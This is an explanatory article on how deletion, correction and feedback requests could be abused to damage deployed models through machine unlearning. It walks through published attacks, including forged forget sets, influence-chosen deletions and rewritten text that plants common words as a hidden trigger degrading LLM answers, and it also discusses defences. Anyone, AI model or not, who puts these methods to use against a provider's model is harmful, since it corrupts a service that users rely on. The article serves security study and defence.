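# Deletion and correction requests as an attack surface on deployed models

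## How deletion and correction requests change a deployed model

People can ask for changes to what an AI model stores and says by requesting the deletion of their data, requesting the correction of a false statement, or pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. The provider, the organisation that runs the model, decides what to do with each request. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists mostly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The provider may adjust the weights again in response to some requests. Researchers call this machine unlearning when the aim is to make the model behave as if certain data had never been in its training set.

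A dishonest deletion or correction request might lower a model's accuracy, weaken its safety training, insert a false claim, or switch on a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal). The possible harm depends on how providers handle requests, and the providers of large consumer chatbots seem to do less with them than unlearning researchers usually assume.

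### The rights behind the requests

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure, often called the right to be forgotten, and a right to rectification, which covers inaccurate personal data. The United Kingdom has kept both in its own version. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents a right to delete personal information that a business collected from them and, since 2023, a right to correct inaccurate information. Under all these laws, a provider can check identities and refuse requests on lawful grounds. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, sets a deadline of one calendar month for responding to GDPR requests, with up to two more months for complex cases. Legislators passed these laws before chatbots were in wide use, and it is not obvious what erasure means once a model has learned from the data. *How Secure Is Forgetting?*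 (Shafi K. P., Nocera and colleagues, 2025) treats the right to be forgotten as covering both the data and their influence on the model, but providers describe something narrower.

### A deletion request

A user who deletes a conversation with Claude chooses which conversation to delete and wrote one side of it, but Anthropic controls what happens next. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the conversation disappears from the user's history immediately and from back-end storage within 30 days, and Anthropic excludes it from future training. It remains in training runs already under way and in models that have finished training, so deleting it does not change the current model's weights.

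OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also has a 30-day limit. Its *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, exempts data that the company has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account for training. Under the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, from October 2026, Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

Requests are harder to handle when they come from someone who may never have used the service, but whose details the model picked up from the web. Under OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, this person sends the details at issue, links to chats in which they appear, reasons for removal and proof of identity. OpenAI weighs the request against the public interest and freedom of expression. If it agrees, the information should stop appearing in ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI does not say how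 it achieves this. An output filter seems the most likely method, because ChatGPT can also find personal details through web search, and changing the weights would not stop that.

Deletion from the weights would be awkward even for a willing provider. Anthropic says it does not link personal data in its training material to particular individuals, so it has limited ability to find one person's data there. Instead, it asks the requester for screenshots, the prompt used or the relevant web addresses. This matters for security because an unlearning run needs a forget set, which is the set of examples to remove. If the provider cannot find those examples in its own files, it has to build the forget set from whatever the requester sends.

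### A correction request

An outsider who requests a correction supplies both the disputed statement and a proposed replacement. Google lets users start such a request from a menu under the answer. OpenAI considers requests for correction or removal in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". Anthropic promises to make a reasonable effort but warns that the complexity of language models may make a correction impossible.

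The requester also controls much of the evidence. When OpenAI reviews a removal request, it judges accuracy from the information submitted with it and says that it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". A court decision or another authoritative source can weigh in favour of removal. This policy is sensible for a company that receives many requests, but it gives a well-documented lie some chance of passing. The provider's response limits the likely damage. If the provider can only block the disputed statement, a false correction hides something true. To replace it with something false, the provider would have to change the model's weights or a memory that the model consults.

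### A thumbs-up

Ratings give users the most direct control over training material. A user writes the prompt, uses it to steer the answer, and then labels the answer good or bad. The provider still decides which ratings to use and how.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that rating a response can send the entire conversation into training, even if the user has opted out of training in general. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar arrangement, in which Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train models on it. Anthropic also separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it. This protects privacy but presumably makes it harder to notice that several hundred unusual ratings came from one account, unless someone checked beforehand.

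When a user who has turned off activity saving sends feedback, Google also receives up to the last 24 hours of their chats. Google's human reviewers assess a sample of chats and suggest better responses, which Google uses to improve its models. The user supplies the prompt and a reviewer writes the improved answer, so an attacker would have to get the reviewer to write a bad one.

Ratings are the only one of the three channels where providers openly say that an ordinary user's request may be used to update the weights. None of the three companies says what share of ratings ends up in training. Ratings are usually applied through preference tuning, which trains a model to make preferred answers more likely and rejected answers less likely.

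### Whether providers change weights on request

These privacy pages from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe deleting stored records, keeping data out of later training and, in OpenAI's case, stopping information from appearing in responses. They don't mention changing a deployed model's weights because one person asked for a deletion or correction. The companies could be doing more than they disclose, but anyone who claims that they already routinely unlearn data at the weight level on request should have to provide evidence.

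The number of requests and the speed of the responses also leave little room for retraining a large model. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) counts 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024, of which the company completed about 98% at least in part. It also received 76,626 correction requests and completed nearly 99% of them. The average response time for both was under 72 hours. OpenAI does not separately report the requests that concerned a model's answers. Many of the total were probably about account data, since its example of a reason for denial is a failure to verify the account.

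Researchers sometimes describe current practice more generously. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the Italian data protection authority suspended ChatGPT in 2023 and OpenAI then introduced ways for users to request erasure. The paper calls this one of the first compliance measures tied directly to unlearning obligations. According to OpenAI, the measure acts on responses, and it is unknown whether it involves any unlearning in the technical sense. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reported that providers were working to build unlearning into their services, but the 2026 privacy pages do not show that they have finished.

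Deletion requests can also change a model slowly, through retraining, and this route deserves more attention than it gets. If a provider removes deleted conversations from its data and trains its next model from scratch, the new model never sees them. This achieves unlearning without a special algorithm, after a delay of months. An attacker who benefits from the absence of certain data could wait for the new model. Experiments on the faster route, in which a request triggers an update to the running model, mostly test a service that a provider could build rather than one publicly known to exist.

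### What unlearning does to the weights

Let $D$ be the training set, $D_f$ the forget set and $D_r$ the retain set, meaning the training examples whose effect should stay. Let $A$ be the training procedure and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact when it gives the same result as training without the forget set:

$$\Pr\big(U(D, D_f, A(D))\big) = \Pr\big(A(D \setminus D_f)\big)$$

The definition compares probability distributions because training is partly random, so two runs on identical data produce different weights. Retraining from scratch satisfies the definition by construction. Another exact method needs less computation. It splits the training data into pieces and trains a separate model on each, so a deletion requires retraining only the model for the affected piece. Shankar and colleagues judge that even this takes too much computation for large language models.

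Approximate unlearning is a cheaper update to the existing model that aims at the same result. Some versions come with a bound. For every set $\tau$ of possible models,

$$\Pr\big(U(D, D_f, A(D)) \in \tau\big) \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr\big(A(D \setminus D_f) \in \tau\big) + \delta$$

$\epsilon$ limits how much the two distributions may differ, and $\delta$ allows a small extra probability of failure. When both are zero, the condition reduces to exact unlearning. Shafi K. P. and colleagues call methods with a formal guarantee "certified" and methods that rely on experimental tests "empirical". Researchers usually apply empirical methods to language models.

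The simplest of these is gradient ascent. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to input $x$. Ordinary training raises this probability for the training examples. Gradient ascent lowers it for the forget set, by minimising

$$L_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Gradient ascent is named for what it does to the model's error on the forget set (the data to be removed), which is to increase it. The objective uses the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that data, which keeps falling without limit as the probability approaches zero. The procedure therefore never reaches a point where it has forgotten enough, and it can keep damaging the model until somebody stops it.

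The usual repair adds a term for the data that should stay:

$$L(\theta) = L_{GA}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the provider protects the retain set. The forget and retain terms work against each other. If the gradient from the forget set (the direction and size of the change it contributes) is much larger than the gradient from the retain set, it dominates the update, regardless of what the provider meant to forget. Shankar and colleagues report that a method that scales both gradients to equal length kept 40% more of a model's usefulness than the standard version, in tests on questions about fictional authors. The retain term protects only the abilities that the retained examples exercise.

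Negative preference optimisation borrows from preference tuning. It treats the forget set as a pile of rejected answers and compares the current model with the model before unlearning, $\pi_0$:

$$L_{NPO}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This objective does have a floor, at zero. It is also gentler than gradient ascent, because it multiplies each example's gradient by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the ratio inside the brackets. At the start $r$ is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the two methods take the same step. The multiplier then shrinks as the model forgets. With $\beta = 1$, it has fallen to about 0.18 once the model gives the unwanted answer a tenth of its original probability. The method's weakness is what Shankar and colleagues describe as a squeezing effect. Because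 probabilities must add up to one, the probability that the unwanted answer loses goes to other answers, often paraphrases of it.

A fourth method fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting change in weights (the task vector) from the original model's weights.

In all four methods, the forget set determines the direction of the update, so someone who chooses what goes into it can influence that direction without any access to the weights. The provider can still limit the update through $\lambda$, the retain set, the step size and the decision when to stop.

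These methods may also leave much of the targeted knowledge in the model. Shankar and colleagues cite an experiment on models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous biology. Changing a model's internal activity, but not its weights, brought its score on a biology test back to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Routine fine-tuning can also undo unlearning. *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which fine-tuning a model on questions about one group of fictional authors restored names that it had stopped producing for another group. A provider that uses approximate unlearning to meet a deletion request may therefore accidentally restore the deleted information with its next update.

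### Who could attack, and with what

Liu and colleagues sort attackers by role, aim, knowledge and timing. The three roles are people who contribute training data, people who submit unlearning requests, and people who only use the model. Including correction adds two more, a customer whom the provider allows to edit a model and a dishonest provider.

| Attacker | Controls | Likely aims |
|---|---|---|
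| Outside requester | The content of a request or rating and the evidence for it, but not the update | Lost accuracy, weaker safety, inserted behaviour, higher cost |
| Data contributor | Some training examples, and often the later request to delete them | Inserted behaviour, lost accuracy, higher cost |
| Customer with editing access | The text of an edit, its target and sometimes its timing | Inserted behaviour, weaker safety |
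| Dishonest provider | The data, the update, the weights and the records | Inserted behaviour or weaker safety under cover of a routine request |

One person can hold several roles, and Liu and colleagues note that attacks generally get stronger as the roles add up. Someone who rates a conversation is both a requester and a data contributor, since the conversation may become training material. What the attacker knows also matters. An outsider who can only send prompts and read answers has what the survey calls black-box access, while a dishonest provider sees everything.

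The least familiar aim is to increase the computation that deletions require. It applies to services that handle most deletions with a quick approximate update and retrain in full only when a set condition is met. Liu and colleagues describe a "slow-down attack" in which a contributor plants training examples so that fewer deletions trigger full retraining. The attack can succeed even if the model keeps working normally. The provider has to retrain in full far more often than it planned, which could tempt it to raise the threshold for retraining or handle fewer requests.

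## Deletion requests for data the model never saw

A provider that builds a forget set from whatever a requester sends may unlearn examples that were never in the training data. Unlearning researchers rarely plan for this. They judge an unlearned model against one trained on $D \setminus D_f$, the training set minus the forget set, and so assume that the forget set came from the training set.

A request to delete a photograph that the model never saw does little harm if the provider retrains from scratch. The training set stays the same ($D \setminus D_f = D$), so the provider pays to train the same model again. Approximate unlearning is riskier because the provider calculates the update from the submitted example without checking that it was in the training set. A forged example therefore also produces an update, even though the model learned nothing from it that the update could reverse.

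Formal guarantees have the same gap, because the bound on approximate unlearning covers only forget sets that come from the training data. A certified method can therefore meet its guarantee on every genuine request and still ruin the model when it processes a forged request for data the model never saw.

### A forged point in two dimensions

Suppose a classifier gives each point $x$ the score $w \cdot x$ and labels it positive if the score is above zero. Training has produced the weights $w = (1,1)$. The classifier gives the positive point $(1,0)$ a score of 1 and the negative point $(-1,0)$ a score of −1, so it labels both correctly.

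With labels $y = \pm 1$, the logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$. One step of gradient ascent with step size 1 changes the weights to

$$w' = w - \sigma(-y\,w\cdot x)\,y\,x, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The multiplier $\sigma(-y\,w\cdot x)$ is near 0 when the classifier assigns high probability to the point's correct label, exactly 0.5 when it assigns both labels equal probability, and near 1 when it assigns high probability to the wrong label.

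If someone asks to delete the genuine point $(1,0)$, the multiplier is about 0.27 and the new weights are about $(0.73, 1)$. The classifier still gets both points right, but with a little less confidence on the deleted one, which is roughly what the requester wanted.

Now suppose that someone asks to delete a positive point $(3,-3)$ that was never in the training set. Its score is 0, so the multiplier is 0.5:

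$$w' = (1,1) - 0.5\,(3,-3) = (-0.5,\ 2.5)$$

The point $(1,0)$ now scores −0.5 and $(-1,0)$ scores 0.5. The classifier gets both wrong, though nobody asked to delete either.

The forged request moved the first weight 5.6 times as far as the genuine one. A factor of 3 comes from the size of the forged point, and a factor of nearly 1.9 from the classifier's uncertainty about it. The provider could refuse points as large as $(3,-3)$, but this would only slow the attacker down. Two requests to delete the smaller point $(1,-1)$ take the weights to $(0.5, 1.5)$ and then to about $(-0.23, 2.23)$, where the classifier again misclassifies both points. The second request does more damage than the first because the classifier now misclassifies the forged point, which raises the multiplier to 0.73. It would take four deletions of the genuine point to do the same.

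### Forged images

In an image classifier the attacker has thousands of pixel values to choose, and can search for the most damaging ones. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, treat this search as an optimisation with two levels. At the inner level, the provider runs its unlearning algorithm on the submitted images. At the outer level, the attacker adjusts the images so that the resulting model does as badly as possible on the data that should stay:

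$$\max_{X}\; L_{\text{retain}}\Big(U\big(f,\,(X,y),\,D_r\big)\Big)$$

Here $f$ is the deployed model, $X$ the submitted images, $y$ their labels, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ the error on the retain set after unlearning. An attacker who has the weights can compute how each pixel affects $L_{\text{retain}}$, because the unlearning update is a differentiable function of the pixels.

The team tested this on CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, and on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and many more classes. They made hard-to-see changes to genuine training images. Each forget set held between 10 and 100 images, and the provider's unlearning run was a single gradient step. Unlearning the unaltered images left test accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 87% to 88%. Unlearning the forged ones cut accuracy to as little as 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. Random guessing would score 10% on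 CIFAR-10, so the damaged model was systematically wrong, like the linear classifier after its first weight changed sign.

Those are the attacker's best results from several forget sets and a search over attack settings. On CIFAR-10 the average drop was nearly as large, at 80 to 82 points for every size of forget set. On ImageNet, forget sets of ten images caused an average drop of 35 points, with wide variation, and the attack became reliable only at 50 images or more. The attacker could also target one CIFAR-10 class while keeping the losses on the others below 10 points. The attacks took little computing time, just over a minute on one processor for CIFAR-10 and up to half an hour for ImageNet.

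Protecting the retain set hardly helped. Huang and colleagues tried two versions of gradient ascent with a retain term, and the largest drops in accuracy on the retained images were still 89 to 97 points, probably because unlearning took only a single step. One version penalises the model for drifting from its original answers, but the model has not yet drifted at the first step, so the penalty doesn't affect the update. The other version keeps training on the retained images, but a model that already fits those images gets little correction from them in one step.

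The team also proves that a linear model can fail in this way. Its weights are the sum of $y_i x_i$ over $n$ training examples, and unlearning subtracts the terms for the forget set. On honest requests this is exact unlearning. The attacker takes $m$ genuine examples and shifts each by a small distance $\varepsilon$ along the direction of the model's weights, with the sign set by its label. If each example has a length of about 1 and the examples are nearly at right angles to one another, a retained example's score, multiplied by its label, goes from about 1 to about

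$$1 - \frac{\varepsilon m}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Once $m$ exceeds $\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon$, this is negative and the model gets every retained example wrong. With 10,000 training examples and shifts half as long as an example, just over 200 forged deletions would be enough.

The proof applies only when there are far more input features than training examples, and Huang and colleagues warn that it does not directly explain what happens in neural networks. Many small shifts add up in the linear model, but in the image experiments the provider averaged the gradient over the forget set, so extra images did not strengthen the attack. The team suspects that a tiny change to an image's pixels can cause a much larger change to its gradient.

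### What the attacker has to see

An outside requester would not normally have the model's weights. Huang and colleagues also tested a black-box attacker, who can repeatedly propose a forget set, see the model's loss after unlearning it, and adjust the images. A company seems unlikely to allow this by accident in a deployed service. Every trial would be a deletion request that the provider carried out, and the provider would have to restore the original model between trials because the search always starts from the same one.

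Even with this power, the attacker did less damage on CIFAR-10. Ten images lowered test accuracy by 36 points on average and 100 images by only 10, because the search gets harder as the number of pixels grows. On ImageNet, 50 images lowered accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 86 points, depending on the starting images. The abstract says the black-box attack brought CIFAR-10 accuracy down to 8.5%, but the largest drop in the detailed results is 38 points, which would leave accuracy at about 49%.

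The transfer experiments are closer to what an outsider could do. An attacker trains an imitation of the provider's model, uses it to find damaging images, and submits them once. Sets of 10 images made this way lowered a separate CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on the retained images by 48 points on average and 68 at most. Sets of 100 lowered it by less than 4. The team did not know how the other model was trained. However, both models had the same architecture and public training dataset, and an attacker would struggle to copy a commercial provider's training data so closely.

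The attacker may not need to know which unlearning algorithm the provider uses. When the team made 20 forged images for one version of gradient ascent and the provider ran another, the largest drops were still 91 to 94 points. The team had full access to the weights and tested only three closely related algorithms.

The attacker also doesn't need to have contributed any training data. Starting from random pixels, the black-box attack lowered accuracy on the retained CIFAR-10 images by up to 67 points, with only 10 images in the forget set. A provider that glanced at the request would presumably notice that the images were noise. Forgeries based on real training images are harder to catch, and most of the automatic checks the team tried failed against the subtler ones.

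Huang and colleagues judged the immediate risk low because few services had deployed unlearning. Nothing on the privacy pages of the large chatbot companies indicates that they have deployed it since.

### Altered data and chosen targets

A contributor who alters their own data can do damage without seeing the model after unlearning. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) considers a developer who hands a trained model to a cloud host. The host answers queries and carries out deletions, but it has only a test set, partly because privacy law discourages it from storing users' data. When a contributor sends images to unlearn, the host has no originals to compare them with.

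The contributor alters the images before requesting their deletion, so that the model loses more than it would from an honest request. The team calls this over-unlearning. Its more effective method moves each image towards the model's decision boundary, where the model gives two classes nearly equal probability. The linear example suggests why this works. The forged point $(3,-3)$ lay exactly on the boundary, and its multiplier was almost twice the genuine point's. The contributor can find the boundary using only the class probabilities that the current model returns to any user.

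Requests to delete 400 altered airplane images, a tenth of that class in the training set, reduced accuracy on airplanes in CIFAR-10 to about 29.5%. An honest deletion of the same images would have left it at 81.7%. With 2,000 altered images, it fell to about 2%. Overall accuracy fell much less. It was 66.4% after the dishonest deletion of 2,000 images, compared with 78.7% after an honest one, so a host that checks only overall accuracy could underestimate the problem.

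The contributor could also steer the model's mistakes toward a chosen class. Before unlearning, the model recognised 878 of the airplanes in the test set. It labelled 5 of them as cats after an honest deletion of 2,000 images, and as many as 378 after a deletion aimed at the cat class. The attack's main weakness is the amount of data it needs, as few individual users would have supplied half of a class. Its effect also depends on the model. With 400 altered images, the main network lost nearly 6 points of overall accuracy, while one of a different design lost between 1 and 2.5.

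Checks are harder still in federated learning, because the central server never sees the training records. Several organisations train a shared model on their own data and send the server only their changes to the model. *FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of banks that share a credit-rating model. A dishonest bank wants the model to give a rival's customer a bad rating. It finds the records in its own data that do most to support the customer's good rating, alters them to look more like the customer, and asks for their removal.

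With two dishonest participants and a 0.3% share of malicious requests, the attack caused errors on an average of 89% of the chosen targets. Unlearning without the attack caused errors on fewer than 8%. Average overall accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, so the other participants would have little reason to suspect an attack. All the participants in these tests had similar data. When their data differed, the success rate fell to 70% on shopping records, 49% on handwritten digits and 84% on CIFAR-10. Competing banks probably have different customers, so the lower figures may be more realistic for them.

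A requester may be able to damage a model's knowledge of a chosen target without forging anything. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that removing one entity from a language model damaged its knowledge of another.

### Facts a language model never learned

People who want their details removed from a language model can't see which details it memorised, so an honest request may list facts that the model never learned. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the harm this causes in *Confess What You Know*, using TOFU, a standard set of questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. They chose 20 authors, taught a model some of the facts about them, and ran gradient ascent with two forget sets. One contained only facts that the model had learned. The other also contained an equal number of facts about the same authors that the model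 had never seen.

After 60 steps with only learned facts, the model's probability for correct answers about other authors had fallen from 0.995 to 0.658. With the unseen facts added, it fell to 0.412 instead. The extra facts made very little difference to the probability of the answers the model was supposed to forget, which ended at 0.312 without them and 0.292 with them.

Kim and colleagues explain the difference with gradients. Let $g_F$ be the gradient of the error on the forget set and $g_r$ the gradient of the error on the retain set. A small unlearning step of size $\eta$ changes the error on the retain set by about

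$$\Delta L_{\text{retain}} \approx \eta\; g_F \cdot g_r$$

When the two gradients point in similar directions, forgetting one set damages the other. Gradients from the learned facts overlapped little with $g_r$, while those from the unseen facts overlapped with it broadly. A learned fact presumably has some weights that matter more to it than to other facts. For an unseen fact, the update can only weaken the general abilities the model would use to guess the answer. The second forget set was also twice as large, which may explain some of the extra damage, but the gradient measurements suggest that the unseen facts were the main cause.

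A careless requester can harm a language model by accident, and an attacker could do so deliberately by padding a request with invented facts. The attack would be clumsy because the model would get worse at almost everything, which the provider would probably notice.

### Common words as cues for forgetting

*Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make the damage harder to notice. The attacker asks the provider to delete information that the model did learn, but rewrites the text so that certain everyday words appear more often. The provider may filter the text before the deletion and train the model further afterwards.

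The attack relies on two weaknesses of unlearning by fine-tuning. One is that the model may keep the knowledge but learn to treat parts of the forget set as a cue for failing to answer. Ren and colleagues give the example of an invented book called *Watermelon on the Moon*. If a model has unlearned the book and a user asks in a single prompt who wrote it and where the Eiffel Tower is, the model may fail on both questions, even though it still has the knowledge to answer the second. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes this as an accidental backdoor triggered by words from the forget set.

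The other weakness is that the unlearning objective does not separate the words that identify the book from the words around them. Written out for the words $x_1, \dots, x_T$ of a text, the gradient ascent objective is

$$L_f = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p\,(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Each term in the unlearning loss lowers the probability of one word given all the words before it. In a sentence that starts "The author of *Watermelon on the Moon*", the term for "Watermelon" depends only on "The author of", which could also begin a question about any other book. The update therefore makes these harmless words part of the cue. An attacker who repeats common words throughout the forget set makes them a stronger cue, and users who happen to type them get worse answers. A retain set may not correct this, because it need not contain the same words.

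The team tested two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Mistral with 7 billion. They trained each model on TOFU, then had it unlearn 5% or 10% of the data using three methods: gradient ascent with a retain term, negative preference optimisation, and training the model to answer "I don't know". The attacker's extra words made up about 2% of the text.

To measure the damage, the team asked about the retained fictional authors, real authors and general facts about the world. The score is the share of the correct answer that the model reproduced, from 0 to 1. The team ran each test with ordinary prompts and again with prompts containing the attacker's chosen words. Before unlearning, Llama scored 0.940 and Mistral 0.680 on the ordinary prompts, and the attacker's words made little difference. The table gives the scores after each model had unlearned 10% of the data.

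| Model and unlearning method | Ordinary prompts, honest request | Ordinary prompts, attack | Prompts with the chosen words, honest request | Prompts with the chosen words, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent with retain term | 0.702 | 0.752 | 0.683 | 0.160 |
| Llama, negative preference optimisation | 0.734 | 0.765 | 0.732 | 0.217 |
| Llama, "I don't know" | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.496 | 0.164 |
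| Mistral, gradient ascent with retain term | 0.426 | 0.378 | 0.405 | 0.056 |
| Mistral, negative preference optimisation | 0.573 | 0.584 | 0.556 | 0.012 |
| Mistral, "I don't know" | 0.499 | 0.515 | 0.437 | 0.192 |

The attack changed scores on ordinary prompts by at most 0.05, usually upwards. On prompts with the chosen words, every score fell by more than half. Mistral lost almost all of its score after negative preference optimisation, so a gentler objective is not necessarily safer. Honest requests lowered scores too. Without any attack, Llama's score on ordinary prompts fell from 0.940 to between 0.549 and 0.734, and a provider used to such losses might not look closely at a few more complaints.

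The attack was weaker when the models unlearned only 5% of the data. Scores on prompts containing the chosen words fell by 0.19 to 0.43, with the smallest drop for Llama under negative preference optimisation. Ren and colleagues think the attack was weaker because a smaller forget set meant fewer training steps.

The results also varied between runs. Each score is an average of five runs. For Llama under gradient ascent, the average was 0.160 and the standard deviation was 0.188, so some runs must have gone much better for the users than the average suggests. For Mistral under negative preference optimisation, the standard deviation was only 0.018, so the attack worked nearly every time.

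The attack still worked with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it updates only a small set of added weights. With gradient ascent, the score on prompts containing the chosen common words fell from 0.737 to 0.093. The model did better on the data it was supposed to have forgotten, scoring 0.354. In this case the score on ordinary prompts also fell, from 0.728 to 0.546, which would have made the attack easier to spot.

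A second set of experiments is closer to a real deletion request. The models unlearned plain text about one real celebrity, whom they knew from their original training, and the team tested them on a different celebrity. The attack reduced scores on prompts with the chosen words by 31% for Llama and 51% for Mistral under gradient ascent, and by 15% and 27% under negative preference optimisation. Users would notice these losses, but they are much smaller than the collapse on TOFU. A request to remove one person's details is more likely to cause losses of this size than those in the table, where the models unlearned 20 of the 200 authors at once.

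In the TOFU experiments, the models began to treat the forget set and the common words as cues at about the same time, between the 10th and 20th steps. A provider that stopped early enough to avoid affecting the common words would therefore have left the requested data in place.

Ren and colleagues tried two repairs from work on poisoned training data. Removing the examples with the highest loss, which should be the odd ones, left average scores on the affected prompts at 0.336 for Llama and 0.181 for Mistral, because the rewritten sentences were too natural to stand out. Further training on clean data raised Llama's average to 0.537 but also brought back some of the forgotten material. They had more success changing the unlearning objective itself, a method they call scope-aware unlearning.

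A provider could also stop accepting text written by the requester, so that an attacker would have no sentences to rewrite. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) proposes a system in which the requester supplies only a minimal identifier, such as a name, and the provider works out what to unlearn.

The attack may be easier to detect than the table implies. The damage stays hidden only if the provider tests the model on prompts that lack the chosen words. But to affect many users, the attacker must choose words that people type often, and those should appear in any decent sample of real prompts. If the provider compared the model's answers on such a sample before and after each deletion, it would have a good chance of catching the attack before release. It could miss the attack completely if it relied on a fixed benchmark of tersely worded questions.

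## Deletion requests for real training data, chosen to do harm

A provider that kept its training data could stop forged deletions by unlearning its own copy of each example instead of the file the requester sent. Huang and colleagues propose this for images. The provider searches its training set for the closest match to each submitted image and runs the unlearning algorithm on the match, so altered pixels never reach the model. But the requester still chooses which examples to delete, and deleting some genuine examples does far more damage than deleting others.

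To see how much the choice of images matters, the team drew 3,000 random forget sets of each size from the CIFAR-10 training images and ran gradient ascent on every one. The worst set of ten images left the model with 30.9% error on the retained images, compared with 3.8% for a normal set. Forged images did much more harm, but these images were all real, so checking that they were in the training set would not have stopped the request.

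An outsider would struggle to find the worst set this way, because the team found it by unlearning all 3,000 and comparing the results. Under gradient ascent, the choice of images mattered most for small forget sets, probably because the provider averages the update over the images and large random sets resemble one another. A deliberate search might still find harmful large sets that random draws miss. Under exact unlearning, which the team tested with 500 random sets of each size, the choice mattered slightly more as the sets grew, because retraining then leaves out more data.

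### Estimating what each deletion would do

An attacker can avoid most of this trial and error by estimating how each deletion would affect a chosen target, such as one image that the model should get wrong. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the error on training example $i$, and $g_t$ the gradient of the error on the target. For one small step of gradient ascent, the estimate is $\eta\, g_t \cdot g_i$, the same product of gradients that predicts damage to the retain set. If the provider retrains instead, the estimate becomes

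$$\Delta L_t \approx g_t^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the total training error and accounts for how the remaining data constrain the weights. Researchers call the resulting estimate the example's influence on the target. The most useful examples for an attacker to delete are those with the largest positive influence.

In the linear model whose weights are the sum of $y_i x_i$, the target's score is the sum of the training examples' contributions. Suppose the target's true label is positive and five examples contribute 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.4. The score is 0.8, so the model labels the target correctly. Deleting the examples with the two largest contributions leaves a score of −0.5 and flips the label. Only one of the other nine pairs would also flip it. Retraining from scratch on the three remaining examples would produce the same wrong label.

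Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting*, built a search on this principle. Deleting an example is a yes-or-no decision, which gradient methods can't handle directly, so the team replaced each decision with a number between 0 and 1. They adjusted all the numbers together to push the target towards a chosen wrong class, then deleted the examples that scored at least 0.5.

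Under four approximate unlearning methods, the chosen deletions succeeded in 98% to 100% of attempts on health survey records about diabetes and in 74% to 82% on CIFAR-10, while random deletions succeeded in at most 10%. The attacker's advantage was smaller but still present under SISA, the exact method that splits the training data and retrains only the affected piece. There, chosen deletions succeeded in 74% of attempts on the diabetes records and 67% on CIFAR-10, compared with 47% and 13% for random ones.

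One set of deletions could also affect many similar targets. When the team tested the same deletions on the 50 test examples most like the original target, the attack succeeded on all of them for the diabetes records and on 85% for CIFAR-10. The attack was weaker when the training data contained many near-duplicates of the deleted examples, which may give providers with very large datasets some protection.

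These attackers had full access to the model. In a separate test, the team used a substitute model to choose deletions, then applied them to image classifiers of a different design. Between 68% and 100% of attempts succeeded, though any wrong answer counted as a success.

A bigger obstacle is that a real requester can usually delete only their own data, which may not include the examples with the most influence on a given target. The attacker in these experiments chooses from the part of the training set that they can access. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) therefore separates "blind" attackers, who do not know the training set, from those who know it or contributed to it. The paper also suggests that honest requests from other users might weaken an attack, because a large provider would process them alongside the malicious ones.

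A group of people could cause harm without calculating how much each record influences the model. Zhao and colleagues randomly deleted records of white people from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, and the model's unfairness between black and white people grew. A provider's own tests could miss such effects if they choose the records to delete at random from the whole training set, which *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports is common.

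### Contributing data in order to withdraw it

An attacker who owns no influential data can create some. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the unlearning usability attack, in which the attacker contributes a few images to the training set and later asks for their deletion. Because the attacker doesn't alter the images in between, the request passes even if the provider compares each file's hash, or digital fingerprint, with the one it stored before training.

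The images come from dataset condensation, a technique that packs the information in many examples into a few synthetic ones. Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be real images of one class, $m_1, \dots, m_k$ the synthetic images, and $\varphi$ a neural network that turns an image into a list of features. Condensation adjusts the synthetic images to minimise

$$\left\| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \varphi(x_i) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \varphi(m_j) \right\|^2$$

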